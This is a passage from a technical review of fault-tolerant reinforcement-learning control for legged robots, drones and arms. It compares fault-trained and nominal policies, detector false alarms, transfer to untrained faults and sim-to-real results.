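Sets of specialists have a clear advantage for a healthy robot, because they can include an unchanged policy trained only in the nominal condition and use it whenever no fault is detected. The robot then performs as well as it would with that policy alone, except during false alarms. The design by Turrisi and colleagues doesn't quite guarantee this, because all its experts depend on a shared network that is also trained on faults.

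### Combining specialists into one student

Teacher-student training can combine several specialists into one policy. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *AcL*, trained separate teachers for 11 conditions of a simulated four-legged robot: no faults, faults in any one leg, and faults in any two legs. Each teacher had its own reward, because a gait that suits one fault may be impossible with another. A single student then learned from all 11 teachers.

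The student has two parts. An encoder reads the last ten time steps and labels the fault with four binary digits. A decoder takes that label and the current observation and produces the commands. The encoder learns from the true labels, and the decoder learns by reinforcement learning with two rewards for resembling the appropriate teacher:

size reward = exp(−distance between the student's command and the teacher's)

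direction reward = exp(cosine of the angle between the two commands)

The size reward is 1 when the commands match and falls to about 0.37 when they are one unit apart. It gives almost no guidance when the student is far from its teacher, which is common early in training for difficult gaits. The direction reward helps then because it rises whenever the student's joints start to move in the right proportions, even if the movements are too small.

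The student copies its teachers but also earns rewards for stable, smooth movement, because the teachers always began with a fixed fault and never practised changing gait. Xu and colleagues changed the student's fault every 300 simulation steps and switched teachers at the same moment. Without the stability rewards, the student couldn't learn to walk with faults, and without the encoder, it failed once faults began.

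In tests, the student's commands moved quickly away from the healthy teacher's when a fault began, and moved back when it ended. This shows that the student had learned separate gaits and could switch between them, but not how well it walked compared with each teacher. Xu and colleagues give no numerical scores for healthy or faulty robots. Comparing the student with its teachers would be especially informative here, because the researchers already had a healthy specialist as a reference.

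A teacher policy can perform poorly outside the conditions it trained on. In *Adaptive Control Strategy for Quadruped Robots in Actuator Degradation Scenarios* (2023), a teacher policy's scores varied widely as the motors weakened, which the researchers attribute to the small number of faults it trained on. In a set of specialists, if the detector selects the wrong one, that specialist also runs outside its training conditions.

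### A walking robot with an arm

Fault information can also change what a robot attempts. Zhong and colleagues worked with a Go2 carrying a robotic arm. The robot normally reaches for a low object at its front right by tilting its body that way, which puts more weight on the front right leg. If that leg has a dead motor, the robot may fall.

Zhong and colleagues' controller has separate policies for the legs and the arm. A fault estimator uses five steps of history to estimate the probability that each leg joint is faulty, and the leg policy receives those probabilities. A second module uses them to adjust the arm policy's body-tilt command. Zhong and colleagues tested versions without each module, along with Robo-Duet. The table gives averages over faults in six joints. Workspace is the volume in which the arm could reach its targets.

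| Controller | Survival, k = 0.1 | Survival, k = 0 | Workspace, k = 0.1 | Workspace, k = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-Duet | 37.5% | 29.4% | 0.25 m³ | 0.19 m³ |
| No fault estimator | 67.7% | 52.5% | 0.44 m³ | 0.34 m³ |
| No tilt adjustment | 90.2% | 70.3% | 0.71 m³ | 0.59 m³ |
| Full controller | 91.8% | 80.8% | 0.73 m³ | 0.66 m³ |

The estimator raised survival by 24 percentage points with badly weakened joints and 28 points with dead ones. Its full benefit may be larger, because the version without it lacked fault information only in its leg policy, while its tilt module received the true fault labels.

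Adjusting the tilt mattered much more with dead joints than with weak ones. With a weakened hip joint on the right hind leg, it reduced survival from 96.5% to 96.2% and workspace from 0.84 to 0.82 cubic metres. These differences are tiny, but they suggest that a false alarm on a healthy robot could restrict the arm's reach for no benefit. The size of that effect is unknown without trials on healthy robots.

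### A limited correction to a normal controller

Another way to protect normal performance is to keep the original controller and let a learned policy make only limited changes. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Fault-Tolerant Control for Quadrotor with Online Transformer Adaptation*, a PID controller tuned for a healthy drone sends the main commands, and a learned policy corrects each command by up to 20%.

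The researchers trained the policy in two phases. In the first, a network with access to the simulated drone's true physical properties compressed them into a short summary, which the policy used to choose its corrections. In the second, an adaptation module learned to reproduce that summary from one second of flight data. This is a form of teacher-student training in which the student learns to copy the teacher's summary instead of its commands. For the module, the researchers tried both a transformer, which can compare any two moments in the flight data, and a simpler convolutional network.

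The table shows the results for a Crazyflie with a 30% thrust loss in one motor. A flight succeeded if the drone stayed within 17.3 centimetres of its target for at least one second.

| Controller | Success | Typical position error |
|---|---|---|
| PID alone | 53% | 1.22 m |
| PID and correction, convolutional module | 86% | 0.15 m |
| PID and correction, transformer module | 95% | 0.13 m |
| Reference without a fault | 100% | 0.06 m |

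The convolutional module's error in reproducing the summary was about 50 times as large as the transformer's, yet its success rate was only nine points lower. Most of the improvement over the PID controller may therefore come from a correction trained with faults, and less from an accurate estimate. A correction that received no estimate would test this, but the researchers didn't include one. They also don't say whether the fault-free reference used the correction or the PID controller alone, so whether the correction worsens fault-free performance is unknown here too.

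The 20% cap is only just large enough for this fault. A rotor's thrust grows with the square of its speed, so a motor that has lost 30% of its thrust needs a command about 19.5% higher to restore it. The largest fault in training, a 36% loss, needs a command 25% higher, and the PID controller has to supply the part above the cap by reacting to the drone's movement.

A wrong correction can still be harmful even with the cap. If the policy reduced the command to one healthy motor by 20%, that motor's thrust would fall by 36%, the same as under the worst fault in training. The cap limits each command, but a healthy drone could still fly worse if the policy kept making the same mistake.

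### False alarms and late detection

Many of the tests above include the effects of the estimator's mistakes, because the robot had to work from its own estimates. But most began with a faulty robot or measured performance only after a fault, so they provide little evidence about false alarms, which matter most on a robot that is nearly always healthy.

The cart example shows why. When healthy and weak motors were equally common, a detector that switched between two specialists beat the best single command if it was wrong less than 16% of the time. Suppose instead that the motor is weak in only 5% of attempts. The best single command is then almost perfect for the healthy motor, with an average penalty of 0.0123. A detector with error rate e on each motor gives

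average penalty = 0.95 · e · 1 + 0.05 · e · 0.25 = 0.9625e

so it now has to be wrong less than 1.3% of the time. Nearly all of its penalty comes from false alarms on the healthy motor.

On a walking robot, a detector may make 50 decisions a second. If it wrongly reports a fault once per 10,000 decisions, it will raise 18 false alarms an hour. Each might last only a fraction of a second, but changing gait mid-stride can cause a stumble.

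A detector can also raise more false alarms in conditions it was not trained on. *Standing Tall* (2025) tested a network that warns of falls in a two-legged robot. The network's average false-positive rate was zero on disturbances like those in its training, but it rose to 0.08 on a broader range and reached 0.13 for pushes from the side. The disturbances were outside forces, not motor faults, but a fault detector could have the same problem on an unfamiliar floor or with a heavy load.

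An engineer can reduce false alarms by waiting for several warnings in a row before switching. At 50 decisions a second, waiting for five warnings instead of one adds 0.08 seconds. Zhong and colleagues' estimator took about 0.05 seconds to identify the faulty joint, so the wait would more than double the delay.

A delay that short can matter on a drone. In *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated the complete loss of one rotor. They paired each of two fault detectors with the same kind of controller, which plans ahead using a model of the drone and isn't a learned policy. The table shows average detection times and the share of 20 flights that succeeded.

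| Situation | Slower detector | Faster detector |
|---|---|---|
| Hovering, propeller lost | 0.216 s, 100% | 0.105 s, 100% |
| Hovering, motor stopped | 0.207 s, 100% | 0.032 s, 100% |
| Following a path, propeller lost | 0.253 s, 60% | 0.184 s, 90% |
| Following a path, motor stopped | 0.225 s, 70% | 0.028 s, 100% |

In a hover, the drone survived either detection delay. When it was following a path at 2 metres per second, the slower detector caused several flights to fail. Twenty flights are too few to confirm the difference for a lost propeller alone, but the same pattern appeared with stopped motors. During take-off, the drone crashed when the fault was detected after about 0.19 seconds but survived when it was detected after 0.02 seconds. It also crashed during take-off with a passive controller that had no detector.

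Neither detector raised a false alarm or missed a failure, which is easier to achieve with complete failures than with partial ones. The faster detector reported a stopped motor only when its speed fell to 20% of the commanded value or less, and a lost propeller only when the missing thrust exceeded 80% of the rotor's maximum, so a motor running at 70% of its commanded speed would not trigger an alarm. A more sensitive threshold would detect it but would also cause more false alarms from wind or sensor noise.

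The harm from an estimation error depends on how the controller uses the estimate. In the cart example with a healthy motor, switching to the wrong specialist gives a penalty of 1, while dividing the command by an estimated k of 0.9 causes a slight overshoot and a penalty of about 0.01. Gradual estimates like HealthNet's therefore have an advantage when the detector's output is slightly uncertain, although a badly wrong estimate can do as much harm as a wrong switch.

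Training can also prepare a policy for detection errors. Zhong and colleagues gave their policy the true fault labels for the first 3,000 training iterations, so that the estimator's early errors wouldn't disrupt learning. They then switched to the estimates, which exposed the policy to the kind of errors it would meet in use. Turrisi and colleagues trained each expert in their mixture only on robots in that expert's own condition. When a leg fails, the healthy expert therefore stays in control until the detector reacts, even though it was never trained on a robot with a failed leg.

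## Tests on faults that were absent from training

No training run can include every way a motor might fail, so some researchers test policies on faults whose severity, joint or type was absent from training. Some policies whose networks shared experience between joints have coped well with faults in joints that had none during training. There is less evidence on new types of fault, and it is more mixed.

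### New severities, new joints and new types

The two-step cart example shows why a new severity and a new type of fault need separate tests. The policy was trained with k = 1 and k = 0.5. It brought the cart from position 1 to position 0 by giving a first command of 1.2 and calculating k from the resulting movement. It could also have earned a perfect score by memorizing two second commands: −0.2 when the cart is at −0.2, and 0.8 when it is at 0.4.

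A test at an untrained severity of k = 0.3 can distinguish the calculating policy from the memorizing policy, although their training scores would not. The first command leaves the cart at 0.64. The calculating policy then calculates k, commands 2.13 and reaches 0. If the memorizing policy uses its response to the closest trained case, it commands 0.8 and stops at 0.4.

The calculating policy handles a weak motor of any severity, but it too can fail on a new type of fault. Suppose the motor is at full strength but adds 0.2 to every command. The first command moves the cart by 1.4, to −0.4, so the policy calculates k as 1.17. It then commands −0.34, and the cart ends at −0.26. If the policy had kept k at its healthy value, the cart would have ended at −0.2, which is slightly better.

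Faults in joints that never failed in training pose a different problem, because an ordinary network has separate connections for each joint's sensors. If only the front right knee fails in training, the connections for the other knees are never trained on failures in those knees. The right response also depends on which joint fails, since a robot has to shift its weight backward if a front leg is faulty and forward if a hind leg is.

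### Untrained pairs of weak motors

Many tests change more than one of these things at once. *Higher-Order Morphology Priors for Quadruped Reinforcement Learning Under Actuator Degradation* (You, Shamsi and colleagues, October 2026) trained a simulated Unitree Go1 with faults in two motors at a time. It used 44 of the 66 possible motor pairs in training and kept the other 22 for testing. In training, 30% of episodes had no faults, 50% capped both motors at 5% to 20% of their normal torque, and 20% had two dead motors. The tests also included milder faults, with torque capped at up to half of normal.

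The researchers compared an ordinary network with several others of about the same size, including one organized like the robot's body. In that network, information passes between neighbouring joints and through larger groups, such as a whole leg or the ring of four hips. They trained each network with and without faults, then tested each trained version under both conditions. The table shows average returns.

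| | Ordinary network | Body-structured network |
|---|---|---|
| Trained nominal, tested nominal | 33.9 | 32.6 |
| Trained nominal, tested with faults | 16.9 | 15.6 |
| Trained with faults, tested nominal | 24.9 | 27.2 |
| Trained with faults, tested with faults | 20.0 | 22.4 |
| Nominal cost | 9.0 | 5.4 |
| Fault gain | 3.1 | 6.8 |

Training with faults improved performance on fault pairs that were absent from training, but reduced performance on a healthy robot. When both networks were trained without faults, the body-structured network performed worse under faults than the ordinary one, but it performed better when both were trained with faults. Its structure therefore helped it learn from faults during training, but did not make that training unnecessary.

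The ordinary network's performance loss on a healthy robot may be partly due to a training failure. With 70% of episodes faulty, perfect training could produce a loss of at most 2.3 times the gain under faults, or about 7.2 points, but the actual loss was 9.0 points. That limit is only guaranteed when the test faults match the training faults, so the comparison suggests a training failure but doesn't prove one. Much of the loss came from poor speed control. On a healthy robot, the network's velocity error rose from 0.05 to 0.31 after fault training, although the robot never fell. Under faults, its survival rate rose from 69% to 88%, but its velocity error also rose, from 0.21 to 0.32. This looks like the overcautious walking that a reward for staying upright can produce.

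These tests show transfer to new combinations of failed motors but provide little evidence about transfer to new joints, because nearly every motor in the test pairs must also have failed in training as part of another pair.

### One leg module for every leg

A stricter test is to damage a leg that never had a fault in training. Guo and Gao (2025), in *Generalized Locomotion in Out-of-distribution Conditions with Robust Transformer*, did this with a controller called the Robust Locomotion Transformer. It works as follows:

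1. For each leg, the controller collects the last ten steps of joint angles, joint speeds and commands, along with the body's motion and the desired speed.
2. A small network converts each leg's data into a list of numbers called a token. The same network, with the same weights, reads every leg.
3. The controller converts the robot's last full set of commands into one more token.
4. A transformer lets the tokens exchange information, and a shared output layer turns each leg's updated token into target angles for its joints.

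Experience with a jammed knee on the front right leg can carry over to the other legs because the same weights process all of them. But the network still has to distinguish the legs. The usual solution is to attach a learned position label to each leg's token, and a policy can then tie what it learns about a jammed knee to the label for "front right". Guo and Gao left the labels out, so the network has to infer each leg's position from the interaction between that leg's token and the token for the last commands.

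In one experiment, a transformer controller was trained on a simulated four-legged Unitree A1, both healthy and with its front right knee locked. The knee of each of the other legs was then locked in turn, and the controller kept the robot walking in all three tests. With Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), an established method that infers a robot's physical properties from its recent movements, the robot quickly fell in two of the tests. ROAM, which chooses among behaviours learned separately in each training condition, failed in all three. A version of the transformer with position labels did almost as badly as RMA.

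The second experiment used a six-legged robot. In training, the robot was either healthy or had one dead motor, in the front right thigh, the middle right thigh or the middle left knee. The tests covered faults in the nine other thigh and knee motors. Each test lasted 20 seconds with a commanded speed of 0.75 metres per second, so a robot that followed the command exactly would walk 15 metres.

Three of the nine motors were on legs whose other motor had failed in training. The other six were on legs that had always been healthy. Averaging the published distances separately for these two groups shows where sharing made the difference:

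| Controller | Legs with a fault in training | Legs always healthy in training |
|---|---|---|
| RMA | 10.9 m | 3.2 m |
| ROAM | 14.4 m | 4.0 m |
| Transformer with position labels | 13.7 m | 6.9 m |
| Robust Locomotion Transformer | 15.3 m | 13.7 m |

All four controllers did fairly well when the new fault was on a leg that had a different fault in training. When it was on one of the other legs, only the transformer without position labels walked nearly the full distance every time. Its shortest average distance for any motor was 12.6 metres, compared with 1.9 metres for the version with labels.

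The published distances may contain copying errors. In five of the nine tests, the averages for the two transformers differ by a whole number of metres, and in three of those by exactly 10, which would rarely happen by chance. However, the times before the first fall support the same ranking. The Robust Locomotion Transformer stayed up for the full 20 seconds in all nine tests, while the version with labels fell early in four of them.

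Guo and Gao also trained a controller for a Go1 with only the front right leg impaired and ran it on the physical robot. They weakened the motors of one leg and tied a hind leg with string so that its knee could not open fully. In ten seconds, the robot walked 2.8 metres with their controller and did not move with RMA. It also went further with their controller when dragging a box with one leg (1.5 metres against 0.4) and when wearing roller skates on its front feet (4.8 metres against 1.2), though neither is a motor fault. The first test was demanding because it combined a new type of fault with a second fault elsewhere, but it compared only two controllers.

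None of these experiments included a transformer trained only on healthy robots, and Guo and Gao give no scores for a healthy robot. Their results therefore show that sharing weights helps training on some faults carry over to others, but not how much the training with faults contributed or how much it reduced performance on a healthy robot.

### Locked joints on a robot arm

The joints of a robot arm differ from one another more than a robot's legs do, but sharing helped with an arm too. In *CAPABLE*, Khoshnazar, Dehghani Tezerjani and colleagues (2026) used a Franka Panda arm controlled by a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. They left the model unchanged and trained a small policy to adjust its commands by up to 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1.

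The policy relies on an encoder that reads each joint's commands and movements over the last 16 steps, using the same weights for all seven joints. The encoder receives no joint numbers or fault labels. It uses the arm's geometry to distinguish the joints by how moving each one would currently move the hand. It learns mainly by predicting how far the joints and the hand will actually move.

In training, Khoshnazar and colleagues locked four of the arm's joints, one at a time. They then tested the arm on 28 simulated tasks with a fifth joint locked, which had never failed in training. The model succeeded 24.8% of the time unassisted and 59.3% of the time with the correction policy, which uses a shared encoder. A comparison policy with the same number of parameters but no shared encoder, which read the history of all the joints together, reached 41.9%. Sharing the encoder therefore accounted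 for about half of the improvement. The researchers repeated the test on eight tasks, excluding each of six joints from the training faults in turn, and found that the transfer was not specific to one joint.

The arm kept its performance when healthy, even though it was healthy in only 10% of the training episodes. Starting from an intact model and limiting the size of the corrections probably helped. A comparison with a correction policy trained only on a healthy arm would have shown how much of the gain came from practice with locked joints rather than from extra training on the tasks.

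Too much sharing can also be harmful. *Beyond Topology* (2025) tests networks with built-in symmetry on a Go2 with each of its 12 motors unpowered in turn. It warns that a constraint stronger than the robot's real symmetry can restrict compensation that depends on position. A policy that treated all four legs as interchangeable would struggle to shift weight backward for a faulty front leg and forward for a faulty hind leg. The transformer's command token and the arm's geometry both address this problem by letting the network recognize a fault the same way anywhere but respond according to its location.

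New types of fault were harder for the arm. Khoshnazar and colleagues tested the policy, without further training, on added damping, added friction, partial strength, a restricted range of motion, and a lock that began late in the task. They say these tests show both where transfer holds and where it fails. Every test used the joint that had never failed in training, so both the joint and the type of fault were new. Comparison with the lock on the same joint can help separate these two effects.

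A policy may handle a new type of fault better if its inputs can still describe the fault accurately. Marquis and Farhood gave their aeroplane policies six numbers: whether each of three control surfaces was stuck, and at what angle. They trained the policies with surfaces stuck at fixed angles and also tested them on faults that changed over time, which the same six numbers could still describe correctly at any instant. The policies that used those numbers to adjust their internal signals handled the changing faults better than the policy that received them as ordinary inputs. The cart motor that adds 0.2 to every command is a harder case, because no value of k can describe it.

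### Lost limbs and dead motors

Other researchers have trained policies for structural damage. In *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs*, Yu, Matthews and colleagues (2025) built robots from identical modules, each with two rods, one motor, a battery and its own sensors. One robot has four modules as legs and a fifth as a flexible spine.

The researchers trained separate expert controllers in simulation for the undamaged robot and for robots that had lost one limb, both hind limbs or all four limbs. They then trained a single transformer to predict the experts' next commands from the last 60 time steps, or about three seconds. The transformer receives no input showing which modules are still attached. It keeps sending commands to the lost modules and receiving their sensor data, and has to infer the damage from its observations.

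On the undamaged robot, the combined policy moved at 105.3% of the original expert's speed, and the difference in distance was not statistically significant. Training with damage therefore did not measurably reduce performance on the undamaged robot. But the original expert is a smaller network that uses only the last three time steps, so the combined policy's longer memory could have offset some loss caused by training with damage.

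In five-second simulations, the combined policy also traveled farther than the original with one hind limb missing, both hind limbs missing, or only one module left. Yu and colleagues tested each case with ten random sets of cut points. They call the cases unseen because the limbs had not been cut at those points in training. However, the same sets of limbs had been missing in training, so the cases are closer to a new severity of damage than to a new kind. The physical robot could also still move under the combined policy with each of the three kinds of damage.

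In a harder simulated test, the robot was missing either two diagonally opposite limbs or three limbs. Neither fault had occurred in training. The robot nearly always went further with the combined policy than with the original.

Losing a limb differs from a motor fault. A leg with a dead or locked motor can weigh the robot down or catch on the ground, which a missing leg can't do. The sensor data also differ, because a detached module still has a working motor that turns when commanded, but its movement no longer affects the rest of the robot. A dead motor doesn't respond to commands, though its leg still pulls on the body.

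Yu and colleagues tested this difference directly by setting the torque of one or two attached modules to zero in simulation. The policy had never trained with a dead motor, so this was a new type of fault. The researchers report that the policy coped reasonably well and did better than the original in most cases. They give individual paths and speeds but no overall average, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge.

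### Training across many bodies

Another option is to train a policy on so many different robots that a damaged one is just another unfamiliar body. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) trained one transformer on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels, and widely varied their weight, joint limits and motor control settings. The policy receives no description of the robot's body. It can use many seconds of past movement, including earlier attempts that ended in a fall, while most walking policies use less than a second.

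The researchers then tested faults on physical robots. When they locked one knee of a walking Go2, the robot tipped forward at first, then learned to lean back onto its other three legs and was walking after 2 to 3 seconds. When they disabled the wheels of a wheeled Go2, it switched to walking, and it rolled again once the wheels worked. After they cut off a robot's lower legs, it stepped in place for 7 to 8 seconds before it began to move forward with large swings of the thigh. One figure caption instead gives this delay as tens of seconds.

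The adaptation times are the only numbers given for damaged robots. Liu, Pathak and Agarwal report no success rates, numbers of repeated trials or results for other controllers with the same faults. Some of the faults may also be less new than they appear. The researchers disabled the wheels by setting their control gains to zero, which removes the motor's torque instead of holding the wheel rigid. Zero is an extreme value of a setting that had varied in training. Three-legged robots, by contrast, were outside the range of bodies in training.

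The simulations with undamaged robots are more informative about normal performance. On ten commercial or research robots that had not appeared in training, the policy covered 96% of the distance to its goal on average, and 98% after five seconds of practice. Specialist policies, each trained on one robot, covered 99%. A general policy that was given each robot's exact dimensions but had a much shorter memory covered only 78%. One policy can thus control many bodies with little loss of performance when it has time to identify the one it is controlling. Training this policy took about 500 times as much computing as training a specialist.

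A delay of several seconds also limits this kind of adaptation. A four-legged robot may survive while the policy identifies the change, but a humanoid or a drone would probably fall or crash first.

### Correcting a policy trained only on healthy motors

Researchers can also train a policy without any faults and make corrections after a fault appears. The original policy may need no correction if the fault is mild, as with the Crazyflie's small power loss.

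*Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* describes a controller that adds small corrections to a policy trained on a healthy robot, without changing the policy. Before deployment, the researchers record the healthy robot's joint movements over its stride. The controller then compares each joint's angle and speed with the recording at the same point in the stride and adjusts its corrections to reduce the difference. A supervisor increases the corrections when the reward stays low and gradually reduces them when performance is normal.

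The researchers tested weakened motors with k between 0.4 and 0.9, constant errors in the commands, heavier bodies, stiffer joints and changes in ground friction. One comparison policy trained with the same kinds and severities of fault in 80% of its episodes. Another also received an estimate of the fault from its recent history. The table shows average returns over 30 runs with moderately weakened motors. HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged runner.

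| Controller | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained nominal | 3,612 | 4,542 | 8,168 |
| Trained with faults | 3,093 | 5,278 | 11,620 |
| Trained with faults, plus fault estimate | 7,548 | 3,128 | 5,754 |
| Trained nominal, plus correction | 7,239 | 5,622 | 13,981 |

Without any training on faults, the correction doubled the nominal-trained policy's return on HalfCheetah and improved it on Ant and Humanoid. The corrected policy's lead over the fault-trained policy is clear only on HalfCheetah, because results on the other two robots varied greatly between runs. The fault-informed policy did best on HalfCheetah but worst on Ant and Humanoid, so having a fault estimate does not guarantee good performance.

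In another test, the researchers introduced a structural disturbance that neither fault-trained policy had encountered in training. Both policies' performance collapsed, while the corrected policy recovered much of its normal performance. This supports the concern that training on a chosen list of faults may not help with others, although the comparison covers only one disturbance.

On a healthy HalfCheetah, the correction changed the average return by less than 0.5%. This is good evidence that it barely reduces normal performance, at least on this robot. The researchers give no fault-free score for the policies trained with faults, so the effect of that training on normal performance can't be compared with the effect of the correction.

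The method is limited because its corrections push the robot back toward its healthy gait. If a leg no longer works, the robot may need a different gait, and these corrections could make matters worse. The corrections are also small, at most 0.15 per command. With k = 0.4, a command of 0.5 produces only 0.2, and adding the full 0.15 to the command raises that only to 0.26. On Humanoid, the corrected policy did worse than the uncorrected one under some severe faults. The researchers applied motor faults only to Humanoid's hips, knees and ankles, because weakening every motor made the robot collapse almost immediately with or without the correction.

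### Learning again after a fault

An older approach lets the robot resume trial-and-error learning after a fault. Schoepp, Taghian and colleagues tested this in *Enhancing Hardware Fault Tolerance in Machines with Reinforcement Learning Policy Gradient Algorithms*. They trained the Ant without faults, then continued its training with the restricted ankle described earlier, a restricted hip or a broken lower leg. They ran each experiment 30 times.

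Policies trained with PPO had returns of 934 to 2,919 immediately after the fault, depending on the damage. After another 300,000 steps, their returns had risen to between 3,006 and 4,681. Healthy training helped, since PPO policies that started again from scratch learned more slowly.

Experience from before the fault was less useful with SAC, which generally did better early on when it discarded everything it had learned. This experience also hindered PPO on a simulated arm with a position sensor stuck at one value. But on an arm whose elbow moved 0.05 radians too far with every command, keeping the PPO policy's weights cut the number of steps needed to reach the same benchmark by 68%. Whether experience from before the fault helps therefore depends on the fault and the learning algorithm.

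Schoepp and colleagues describe the adaptation as taking minutes, but that is how long a computer needs to run the simulation. At 0.05 seconds per step, 300,000 steps would take a physical robot more than four hours of continuous movement, and its early attempts could cause further damage. They also mention an earlier method that avoids most of this practice. It first uses a simulator to map many possible behaviours and their expected performance, and the damaged robot then tries the most promising ones until it finds one that works. A physical robot using this method recovered within minutes.

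### Where researchers have assumed transfer

Symmetry is a common reason for testing only some joints. Turrisi and colleagues tested failures in the left legs of a Go2 and expected failures in the right legs to produce mirror-image behaviour. That expectation is reasonable for the robot's body, but an ordinary network doesn't automatically apply what it learns on one side to the other. Guo and Gao's six-legged robot provides a direct check, because it was trained with a dead motor in the front right thigh and tested with one in the front left thigh. It walked 13.4 metres with their controller and 2.6 metres with RMA. An engineer who relies on symmetry has to build it into the network or swap the left and right sensor readings and commands.

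Researchers have measured transfer to faults in joints that had no faults during training on a six-legged robot and an arm. In both cases, the networks applied the same weights to several joints. The clearest test of transfer to more severe faults used the simulated Ant. Okamoto and colleagues trained policies with leg strength reduced to no less than half, and the policies could still walk when one leg had almost no strength. Most other tests of severity also changed which joints were faulty or which faults were combined.

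Transfer from one type of fault to another is the least certain. The modular robot's policy, trained with missing limbs, had some success with dead motors. The arm's policy, trained with locked joints, handled some other types of fault but not all. Zhong and colleagues note that robustness to a predefined set of faults doesn't fully address failures outside that set.

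## Evidence from physical robots

The policy that scores best in simulation can be the worst on a physical robot. In a 2025 Delft University of Technology study of two racing drones, policies trained on one exact model of each drone scored best in simulation but failed within seconds in flight. The study varied physical properties such as thrust and drag and did not include motor faults, but it shows why simulated results on fault training need to be checked on hardware. Few researchers have compared policies trained with and without faults on the same physical robot.

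### Why a healthy robot can be off-distribution

A simulator models a healthy robot with one set of numbers for its mass, friction, motor strength and delays. The real robot has slightly different numbers, and they drift as the battery drains and parts wear. He and Xu list motors, contacts and time delays among the things simulators get wrong. A policy trained on a single exact model therefore runs outside its training distribution on a real robot, even when nothing is broken.

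The one-step cart example shows how a mismatch between the simulated and real motors can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose the real cart's healthy motor has k = 0.9, while the simulator assumes 1. A policy trained only on the simulated healthy motor commands 1 and leaves the real cart at 0.1, for a penalty of 0.01. A policy trained on an even mix of healthy and weak motors commands 1.2 and leaves it at −0.08, for a penalty of 0.0064. With the simulated healthy motor, the first policy had the lower penalty, 0 compared with 0.04. The second does better on the real cart because the real motor's strength lies between those of the two motors it trained on.

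If the real motor is instead slightly stronger than the model (k = 1.1), the nominal-trained policy's penalty is again 0.01, but the fault-trained policy's rises to 0.10. Weakening motors in training prepares a policy for a robot weaker than its model, but not for a stronger one. Simulation can therefore overestimate or underestimate how much fault training reduces nominal performance.

A policy trained without motor faults may also fail on hardware because its training lacked ordinary variation in friction, mass and delay. Any kind of randomization might have fixed that, so a fair hardware test would compare two policies trained with the same ordinary randomization, with motor faults added to the training of only one.

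Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish methods that bring the simulator closer to the robot from methods that accept the mismatch and train a policy to tolerate it or adjust to it. He and Xu describe SimOpt, a method of the first kind, which adjusts the range of simulated conditions until simulated movements match those recorded on the real robot. But recordings of a healthy robot contain little information about how it would move with a jammed knee, so they can only correct the model of the healthy robot.

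### Racing drones with different amounts of randomization

In *One Net to Rule Them All*, the Delft researchers flew two drones, called the 3-inch and the 5-inch after their propeller sizes. The smaller one has about half the thrust-to-weight ratio of the larger, and its motors spin about 50% faster. Both flew a figure-eight course with seven gates, each 1.5 metres square. A small network took the drone's current state and the positions of the next two gates as input and set all four motor commands 1,000 times a second.

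The reward was the distance gained toward the next gate, minus a small penalty for fast rotation and 10 points for a collision. An attempt lasted up to 12 seconds but ended early if the drone crashed or missed a gate. A policy could therefore score badly by flying slowly or failing soon after the start.

The researchers estimated the physical parameters of each of the two drones from manual flights, then trained four specialist policies per drone. One specialist trained on the exact estimates. For the other three, the simulator randomly varied the parameters by up to 10%, 20% and 30% respectively, in either direction. A ninth, general policy trained on parameter ranges wide enough to include both drones. Every policy trained for 100 million steps.

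The parameters included drag, total thrust, motor response time and how strongly each motor turned the drone. Varying the last of these is similar to mild fault injection, since a weak motor turns the drone less. The researchers estimated that, even without a fault, the 3-inch drone's fourth motor had 23% less effect on roll than the average of the other three.

The table gives average rewards. The simulated figures come from 1,000 runs and the real ones from three flights of up to 12 seconds.

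| Training | 3-inch, simulated | 3-inch, real | 5-inch, simulated | 5-inch, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 78.6 | 8.1 | 99.4 | 13.0 |
| 10% | 77.6 | 59.7 | 92.8 | 72.2 |
| 20% | 69.0 | 55.6 | 88.3 | 71.3 |
| 30% | 60.0 | 53.6 | 74.0 | 62.9 |
| General | 64.7 | 49.3 | 76.8 | 61.1 |

In simulation, each increase in randomization lowered a specialist's reward. In real flights, the specialists without randomization passed 5 to 13 gates before their flights ended, while those with 10% randomization passed 38 to 47. If the exact model counts as the nominal condition, 10% randomization lowered the 3-inch drone's result by 1 point in simulation and raised it by about 52 points in reality.

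The real drones needed some randomization in training to fly the course at all, but increasing it beyond 10% made them slower. The 5-inch drone averaged 8.7 metres per second with 10% randomization, 8.1 with 20% and 7.0 with 30%. The 3-inch drone averaged 7.1, 6.5 and 6.4. The general policy earned 17% less reward than the 10% specialist on the smaller drone and 15% less on the larger. The best amount of randomization may be below 10%, since the researchers tested nothing between 0% and 10%.

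The ranking of the randomized policies is less certain than the failure of the exact-model policies. On the 5-inch drone, the 20% specialist passed 48 or 49 gates per flight and the 10% specialist 46 or 47, although the 10% specialist earned more reward. The general policy also passed more gates than the 30% specialist on that drone. The researchers conclude that their reward doesn't match lap time perfectly. They seem to have flown only one trained network for each level, so some of the smaller differences could come from chance in training.

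Repeat flights with the same network were very consistent. The first flight used a full battery and the third used a nearly empty one, which should weaken all four motors slightly. Even so, no randomized policy's reward fell by more than 2% between those two flights.

The researchers also swapped the specialist policies between the two drones in simulation. The swapped specialists crashed in 99.8% to 100% of runs, usually after one to four gates, and 30% randomization did not prevent this. The general policy crashed in 5.4% of runs on the 3-inch drone and 1.2% on the 5-inch one. The researchers attribute the specialists' failure to training ranges that did not overlap. For the same reason, a policy trained with motors 30% weaker than normal may be no better prepared for a motor that stops working entirely.

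### Why added history did not help the general policy

The general policy had no memory and no direct measurement of which drone it was flying. The researchers tried giving it the last one to three commands or states, taken either from consecutive time steps or a tenth of a second apart, and also tried giving it the drone's true physical parameters. None of these inputs clearly helped.

This is surprising because there was room to improve. In simulation, the general policy scored 14 points below the exact-model specialist on the 3-inch drone and 23 points below on the 5-inch drone. Missing information can't be the whole explanation, as with the Crazyflie network that received the size of its power loss. A conflict between the drones is also unlikely unless the network was too small. Imperfect training is a likely cause. The researchers suggest longer training, different training settings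 or another way of presenting the parameters.

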